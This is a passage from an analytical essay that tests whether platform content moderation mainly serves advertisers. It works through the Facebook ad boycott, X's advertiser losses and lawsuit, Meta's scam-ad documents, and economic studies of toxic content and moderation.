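An entry in the database gives the ground for a moderation decision, but not the company's reason for having the rule. Suppose a user in Lisbon threatens to kill a neighbor. The threat is a crime, and it also breaks the rules of every large platform. A reviewer will normally apply the company's rules, which are much the same everywhere and don't require an opinion on Portuguese law, so the database records a breach of terms. The company may have written that rule to satisfy regulators, to reassure advertisers or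 to protect people like the neighbor. A platform can also record a post as illegal when it would have removed it anyway for the sake of its advertisers.

Other companies can also force a platform to moderate. Fling, an app founded in 2014 for sending photos to strangers, filled up with pornographic images aimed at women, and Apple removed it from the App Store. Fling then had to satisfy Apple before it could consider what advertisers thought. Its staff worked day and night on a version that would meet Apple's guidelines, but the app never recovered.

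Roberts has always acknowledged the law's role. In 2022 she told Marketplace that moderators check posts against company rules or a particular country's legal requirements. Her view could be reconstructed as holding that the law sets a minimum and commercial interest decides what happens above it. That is plausible for spam, nudity and insults in the United States, but less so where the law also regulates the design of the service, as it now does in Europe.

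### The market defense

Free-market writers accept most of what Roberts says about motive but deny that it is a criticism. According to Libertarianism.org's entry on content moderation, owners who want to maximize the value of their platforms will adopt "whatever rules most satisfy their users". A site that drives its users away has no audience to sell to advertisers. In an internal memo that leaked in 2015, Twitter's chief executive, Dick Costolo, wrote that the company was losing "core user after core user" because it had failed to deal with trolls.

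Defenders also argue that platforms have a right to moderate. The Cato Institute (2024) describes moderation policies as rules, protected by the First Amendment, that organizations use to "create their preferred spaces". TechFreedom (2025), another free-market group, told the US Federal Trade Commission that moderation decisions are the platforms' own protected speech. On this view, a platform is as free to choose rules that suit its business as a newspaper is to choose which letters to print. This argument may settle what the government can forbid, but it doesn't explain why platforms choose the rules they do.

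The weak point is the link between satisfying users and making money. That link is strongest when users can compare rules and leave. Public Knowledge's *Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation* (2025) says that users often had "no recourse and no alternatives" when platforms removed their posts or accounts, because many platform markets were not competitive. In *The New Governors*, Klonick says that social networks complement each other more than they compete, so someone who dislikes Twitter's rules can't get the same thing by moving to Instagram. One could also infer a reply from Roberts's work on secret rulebooks, which is that users can't compare rules that companies won't show them.

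Users also want different things from moderation. In a survey of more than 16,000 Reddit users, half of those who would not recommend the site blamed hateful or offensive content or the community behind it. Among the most dissatisfied users, 35 percent of complaints were about heavy-handed moderation and censorship. Reddit could not satisfy both groups with one rule. When users disagree, a company has to decide whose wishes to follow, and advertisers' preferences may determine its choice.

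### When everything counts as brand protection

A company's reputation can mean its standing with users, advertisers, investors, regulators and the press. If "brand" covers all of these, every other explanation of moderation can be restated as brand protection. Google's refusal in Turkey protected its reputation with users elsewhere, obeying the Digital Services Act protects a company's reputation with regulators, and preventing harm protects its reputation with all of these groups.

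The broad claim that platforms moderate to protect their brands can fit any decision a platform makes, so it doesn't explain why the platform chose one over another. In 2016, Facebook's moderators deleted Nick Ut's 1972 photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook's trainers had used the image as an example of what to remove because it showed a naked child in distress, photographed without her consent. The company restored it after more than a week of critical coverage around the world. A defender of the broad claim can say that Facebook deleted the picture to protect its brand from complaints about nudity, and restored it to protect its brand from the press. The defender could have explained just as easily why Facebook left the picture up, or why it never restored it, if either had happened.

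A narrower version of Roberts's argument avoids this problem by claiming only that moderation follows advertisers' interests where they differ from users'. Roberts's remark that the brand matters because it attracts advertisers suggests this version. The narrower version excludes decisions that the law requires. Advertisers and users may each want content kept or removed, which gives four situations, and this version makes a distinctive prediction only in the two where they disagree.

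| What advertisers want | What most affected users want | What the narrower version predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Removal | Removal, as the rival accounts also predict |
| Removal | The post to stay | Removal or restriction |
| Nothing in particular | Removal | Little effort to remove it |
| Nothing in particular | The post to stay | The post stays, as the rival accounts also predict |

Most beheading videos belong in the first row, so they are poor evidence of motive. The Agha-Soltan video probably belongs in the second row, and YouTube kept it, which counts against the narrower version. Twitter's years without an engineer for harassment may belong in the third row, since abusive replies can distress a user for days without appearing beside an advertisement. But Twitter's early leaders also believed in policing speech as little as possible, which would have produced the same neglect.

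A fair test has to establish what advertisers and users want before looking at what the platform did. Otherwise, a defender of Roberts's argument can always infer the advertisers' wishes from the outcome. The test also has to account for platforms that stop showing ads beside a video but leave the video up, which can satisfy both advertisers and users. The narrower version of the argument would be wrong if companies repeatedly protected users knowing they would lose advertising revenue, or kept posts that users valued and advertisers had asked them to remove. The changes at X (formerly Twitter) and Meta come closer to such a test than anything in Roberts's interviews.

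## What happened when moderation was cut or advertisers left

In the late 2010s, major brands left YouTube because they did not want their ads beside objectionable videos, and YouTube responded with stricter moderation. Madio and Quinn, in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, cite a study which found that creators then shifted some of their effort to Patreon, a site where fans pay them directly.

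The episode is good evidence that advertisers influence moderation, but it does not show that moderation exists mainly for them, which Roberts's argument requires. YouTube had paid people to remove videos since 2006, before it was profitable. Advertisers could change some of a site's rules even if it moderates mostly to keep its users. Stronger evidence would be a platform that follows its advertisers against its users' wishes, or that neglects harm to users when advertisers don't mind it.

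### The Facebook boycott of July 2020

In the summer of 2020, civil rights groups asked companies to stop buying Facebook ads for July to protest the site's handling of hate speech and misinformation. More than 1,000 of Facebook's over 9 million advertisers publicly joined (Hsu and Lutz, 2020, *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?*). Three weeks in, Microsoft, Samsung, Starbucks and Wells Fargo had made the largest cuts in daily ad spending (Abril, 2020, *These big companies have cut the most daily ad dollars*). If Facebook moderated mainly to satisfy advertisers, a public boycott by companies this large should have changed its rules considerably.

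The advertiser boycott of Facebook seems to have changed little. According to InfluenceWatch, Facebook agreed to add a civil rights position to its executive team but refused the campaign's demands to remove more content. InfluenceWatch is a website run by a conservative research group that opposed those demands.

Facebook could afford to refuse the boycotters' demands. Its 100 biggest advertisers supplied 16 percent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2020, according to ETCentric's *Evaluating Possible Impact of Recent Ad Boycott on Facebook*. Hsu and Lutz found that the top 100 spent 12 percent less in July. That cut amounts to about 2 percent of Facebook's revenue, and its total ad revenue still grew 10 percent year on year in the first three weeks of the month. Most of its income came from small businesses, according to Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue*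 (2020). Many boycotters also needed Facebook more than it needed them. At DEG, an advertising agency in Kansas, 60 percent of clients joined the boycott, but four out of five planned to return in August because they could not afford to stay away.

Advertisers therefore don't all want the same thing. A local shop has less reason than Starbucks to worry about the post above its ad. Roberts could say that Facebook followed the advertisers who supplied most of its money. That is plausible, but it makes brand safety a weaker explanation of Facebook's rules, because brand safety mainly concerns big brands.

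Hsu and Lutz judged that the boycott may have hurt Facebook's reputation more than its profits. A company that put its reputation first would have had good reason to concede more. Facebook's leaders may also have sincerely objected to removing more speech, but because the company lost so little money by refusing, we can't tell from the boycott how much that belief influenced them.

### Twitter under Elon Musk

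Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. He cut its staff deeply, including in trust and safety, and relaxed its moderation. GroupM, the world's largest buyer of advertising space, soon classified the site as "high-risk" for brands, and companies such as Balenciaga paused their ads or left, as Madio and Quinn recount.

X's finances became public again in 2026, when its parent company, SpaceX, filed to sell shares. Advertisers spent $4.5 billion on the site in 2021, the last full year before Elon Musk bought it, and $2.3 billion in 2023. The total fell to $1.73 billion in 2024 and rose to $1.84 billion in 2025, according to MediaPost. The 2025 figure is 59 percent below that of 2021. Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public* reports that SpaceX attributed a $595 million drop in 2024 to a "loss of advertising partners".

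Roberts's argument implies that a company that loses advertisers over moderation should restore the moderation they want. X instead took some of its advertisers to court. In August 2024 it sued the World Federation of Advertisers over an alleged illegal boycott, and in February 2025 it expanded the case, which eventually covered more than a dozen major companies (The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk's advertising boycott lawsuit against X's former sponsors*). The suit focused on the federation's Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), through which advertisers bargained with platforms over safety standards. Days after X sued, the federation said it would close GARM.

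In March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit. She ruled that X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers (Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026)), even if it had lost revenue or had to cut its prices (Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026)). But advertisers gave up their main means of jointly pressuring platforms that July, when the federation agreed in a settlement not to revive GARM or set up anything similar (Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*).

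Some big advertisers have returned. Digiday's *X's advertiser base is beginning to resemble its pre-Musk era* (2026) lists the ten that have spent the most on X in the United States this year, as estimated by the research firm Sensor Tower. They include Comcast, Amazon, Google and American Express. They also include SpaceX and its AI business, xAI, whose spending on X was almost 47 times what it was a year earlier. Because SpaceX and xAI are in the same group as X, their spending doesn't show whether outside companies trust the site again.

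X is the clearest case against the claim that platforms moderate mainly for advertisers. Its owner loosened moderation, lost more than half of the platform's advertising revenue and fought the advertisers, though he had no ready substitute for their money. X's subscription revenue has grown faster than its advertising revenue (Semafor), but fewer than 1 percent of users pay for X Premium (Social Media Today).

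Roberts could reply that Musk is an exception. She wrote in 2016 that social media firms have to stay appealing to shareholders, but Musk had taken Twitter private and was rich enough to absorb losses that would have gotten most chief executives fired. This reply is reasonable, though she would have to concede that an owner's convictions can override the commercial motive. She could also reply that the losses prove her point, because a platform that stopped protecting its brand lost its advertisers. That shows moderation helps a platform's business, but a company can benefit from moderation it does for other reasons.

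Advertisers reportedly left X over its lax approach to hate speech (Engadget, *Judge tosses out X's advertiser boycott lawsuit*), but moderation was not the only thing that drove them away. Bruce Daisley, a former Twitter executive, told Fortune (2026) that he found it "astonishing" for a platform to threaten to sue companies for not spending money with it. He said marketers he had spoken to "just want nothing to do with the brand, the product, or the audience", so stricter moderation alone might not have brought them back.

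### Meta's looser rules and the tools that protect advertisers

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, including speech about immigrants and transgender people. If Meta moderated mainly to satisfy advertisers, and advertisers wanted such posts removed, Meta would likely have either kept the rules or lost advertising revenue by relaxing them.

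Meta's total revenue, nearly all of it from advertising, shows no clear loss after the company loosened its moderation rules. Meta took in about $90 billion in the first half of 2025. That is more than half of the roughly $160 billion that internal estimates from late 2024 imply for all of that year, even though advertisers usually spend most in the months before Christmas. Revenue might have grown faster under the old rules. Meta also has millions of small advertisers with few good alternatives, as it did in 2020, and its changes were milder than Musk's.

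Tools that control where ads appear may also have reduced advertisers' interest in what Meta removes. They generally work like this:

1. Software rates posts for how suitable they are to appear near advertising.
2. The advertiser chooses how cautious to be, and on some platforms can also list words or accounts to avoid.
3. When a user scrolls to a space for an ad, the platform checks the posts around it.
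4. If those posts are too risky for one advertiser, the platform shows an ad from a less cautious one, or moves the ad elsewhere in the feed.

Ad placement tools keep ads away from abusive posts but leave the posts up. Suppose a woman opens a discussion of her own news article and finds 20 replies, three of which abuse her for her religion. A bank with cautious settings can be sure its ad won't appear next to those three, but she still reads them. Removing them would have protected her too, but the platform would have lost the traffic they bring.

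The narrower version of Roberts's argument holds that when advertisers and users disagree, moderation follows the advertisers. If so, better ad placement tools should lead to looser rules, because advertisers no longer need a post removed to keep their ads away from it. Meta's changes fit that prediction, but Meta may instead have wanted to please a new US administration hostile to fact-checking, or its leaders may have thought the old rules had gone too far. Evidence that Meta loosened its rules soonest where its placement tools worked best would favor Roberts's explanation.

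Ad placement tools keep an ad away from a particular post, but they can't separate a company from the reputation of the whole site. The marketers who told Daisley they wanted nothing to do with X were worried about the site itself.

### When the advertiser causes the harm

In November and December 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents in which advertisers themselves were the problem. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Its staff estimated that users saw 15 billion ads a day that showed clear signs of fraud. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the stories.

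The documents show how managers weighed harm to users against money, which is the kind of evidence Roberts lacked at MegaTech. They concern ad review, though, which is not quite the same as moderating users' posts. Revenue and brand protection also conflict here, because scam ads bring in money but would embarrass the company if a newspaper found them.

In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take action that would cost more than 0.15 percent of total revenue, or about $135 million. That limit was less than 2 percent of what ads for scams and banned goods would bring in over six months at the 2024 rate. Meta banned advertisers only if its software calculated at least a 95 percent chance that they were committing fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more to win ad auctions.

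The 95 percent rule shows how a company weighs wrongful bans against the frauds it allows. If 100 advertisers each have a 95 percent chance of being frauds, banning them all stops 95 frauds and wrongly excludes five honest businesses. A company that considers this ban no better or worse than leaving the group alone is treating one wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as one fraud it allows. Meta's real ratio is less certain, because it could also charge suspected advertisers higher prices instead of banning them or leaving them alone. But a company that put users' safety first would be unlikely to set the bar so high.

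Meta was more lenient with customers who spent more. It blocked small advertisers only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some large accounts could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. MegaTech had been similarly lenient with its most valuable uploaders. In a sample of banned ads, most of the spending came from protected accounts of Meta's big Chinese advertising partners. In May 2025 a Meta employee asked whether the company would punish those partners, and a colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

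The strongest support for Roberts's argument is a 2022 document showing that Meta rated scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who posed as celebrities or major brands. The stated reason was that these scams risked upsetting advertisers and public figures, which threatened engagement and revenue. Ordinary users got less attention. In 2023 staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of them. Yet by early 2023 Meta had also laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands.

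The law also mattered, though partly as a cost to weigh against revenue. A November 2024 document put revenue from the legally riskiest scam ads at $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than "the cost of any regulatory settlement". According to the document, leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation.

Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the documents "present a selective view". He called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", because it counted many legitimate ads, but did not provide a corrected figure. He said the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and denied that company policy was to act only when forced. According to Stone, user reports of scam ads had fallen 58 percent in 18 months, and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. He also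 said charging suspect advertisers more had slightly reduced total ad revenue in tests, so Meta had accepted some loss. The documents also include targets for cutting the share of revenue from banned ads from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 5.8 percent in 2027.

Even with those corrections, the documents show managers limiting user protection for the sake of revenue. That supports Roberts's 2018 claim about revenue better than her usual one about brands. It may not fully apply to ordinary posts, because a manager can use an ad's price to calculate what removing it costs, and few individual posts have a price.

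### What toxic posts earn

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) uses an experiment to estimate what a platform gains from toxic posts. The researchers recruited 742 people in the United States in July 2022, mostly through Twitter ads, and had them install a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded what they did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic posts and comments from 391 of them, chosen at random, while the other 351 saw everything.

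The extension scored each text from 0 to 1 for toxicity and hid anything above 0.3, roughly the level at which three in ten people would call a comment toxic. It removed about 7 percent of what the treated group would have seen. The platforms did not know the texts were being hidden, so their algorithms could not adjust.

| Site | Change in time spent per day | Change in ads seen per day |
|---|---|---|
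| Facebook | 1.3 minutes less (9 percent) | 2.3 fewer (27 percent) |
| YouTube | 0.6 minutes less (7 percent) | Not measured |
| Twitter | No clear change | 0.6 fewer (6 percent), on weaker evidence |

People also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social sites, such as Reddit. A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people suggests why toxic posts hold attention. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments. But they rated a hateful post as less entertaining than a similar neutral one, so they may not have enjoyed them.

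The sample was small, consisted of heavy desktop users, and had a higher share of Democrats than American Twitter users as a whole. The effect on overall engagement is less certain under a stricter statistical method. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues kept their main conclusions in a May 2026 revision.

If the result holds, a platform that hides toxic posts loses some advertising income, at least at first, so an ad-funded company that removes them must have some other reason. Roberts would point to pressure from advertisers. The reason could also be the law, the staff's convictions or the fear of losing users over years instead of weeks. A six-week experiment can't show which of these explains the removals.

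Advertisers might also make up the loss by paying more for space on a cleaner site. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suspect that advertisers would respond only slightly. They note that the price of showing an ad 1,000 times on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. But X's advertising revenue fell again in 2024, even though prices were supposedly higher than before Musk arrived. If those prices are representative, advertisers reacted mainly by buying fewer ads, so the price alone understates how much they cared.

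### Would a platform moderate if advertisers didn't care?

The economic model in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) assumes that an ad-funded platform earns a fixed amount for each user, whatever people post. It therefore leaves out advertisers' concerns about brand safety.

Users range from mild to extreme. They all enjoy posting, and extreme users enjoy it most. They also enjoy reading, but dislike anything more extreme than their own posts. The platform sets a limit and removes every post beyond it. This drives out the extreme users who wrote those posts, but it can attract mild users who had stayed away.

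With one set of values that fits the model, chosen here for illustration, only 49 percent of potential users join an unmoderated site, because the mildest half find it too unpleasant. If the platform removes the most extreme 20 percent, the remaining 80 percent all join. The platform gains users and advertising revenue, even though no advertiser asked for moderation. With the same values, a subscription site would set a much stricter limit and keep only the mildest 46 percent, because it earns more from fewer people who will pay for a pleasant site.

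Liu and colleagues find that ad-funded platforms are generally more likely to moderate than subscription platforms, but do it less strictly when both moderate. If users care much more about posting than reading, neither kind of platform moderates.

Madio and Quinn start from an assumption closer to Roberts's. In their model, unsafe content damages advertisers' reputations, while users may dislike or enjoy it. The platform weighs the advertisers it gains by removing such content against any users it loses. It removes more than is good for society when advertisers have a lot to lose and users hardly mind the content. It may remove nothing when users strongly want the content and advertisers lose little from it.

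An ad-funded platform may moderate in both models, though the economists assumed different reasons in each. Neither model can establish why real companies moderate. But the model with indifferent advertisers shows that a company can moderate entirely for profit without trying to protect advertisers' brands.

Liu and colleagues also compared the written rules of 103 social media platforms. Only two did not moderate, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. But subscription platforms tended to have more restrictive rules than ad-funded ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if moderation existed mainly for advertisers. However, written rules are an imperfect guide to what a company enforces, and subscription platforms have other reasons to moderate, including the law and app store requirements.
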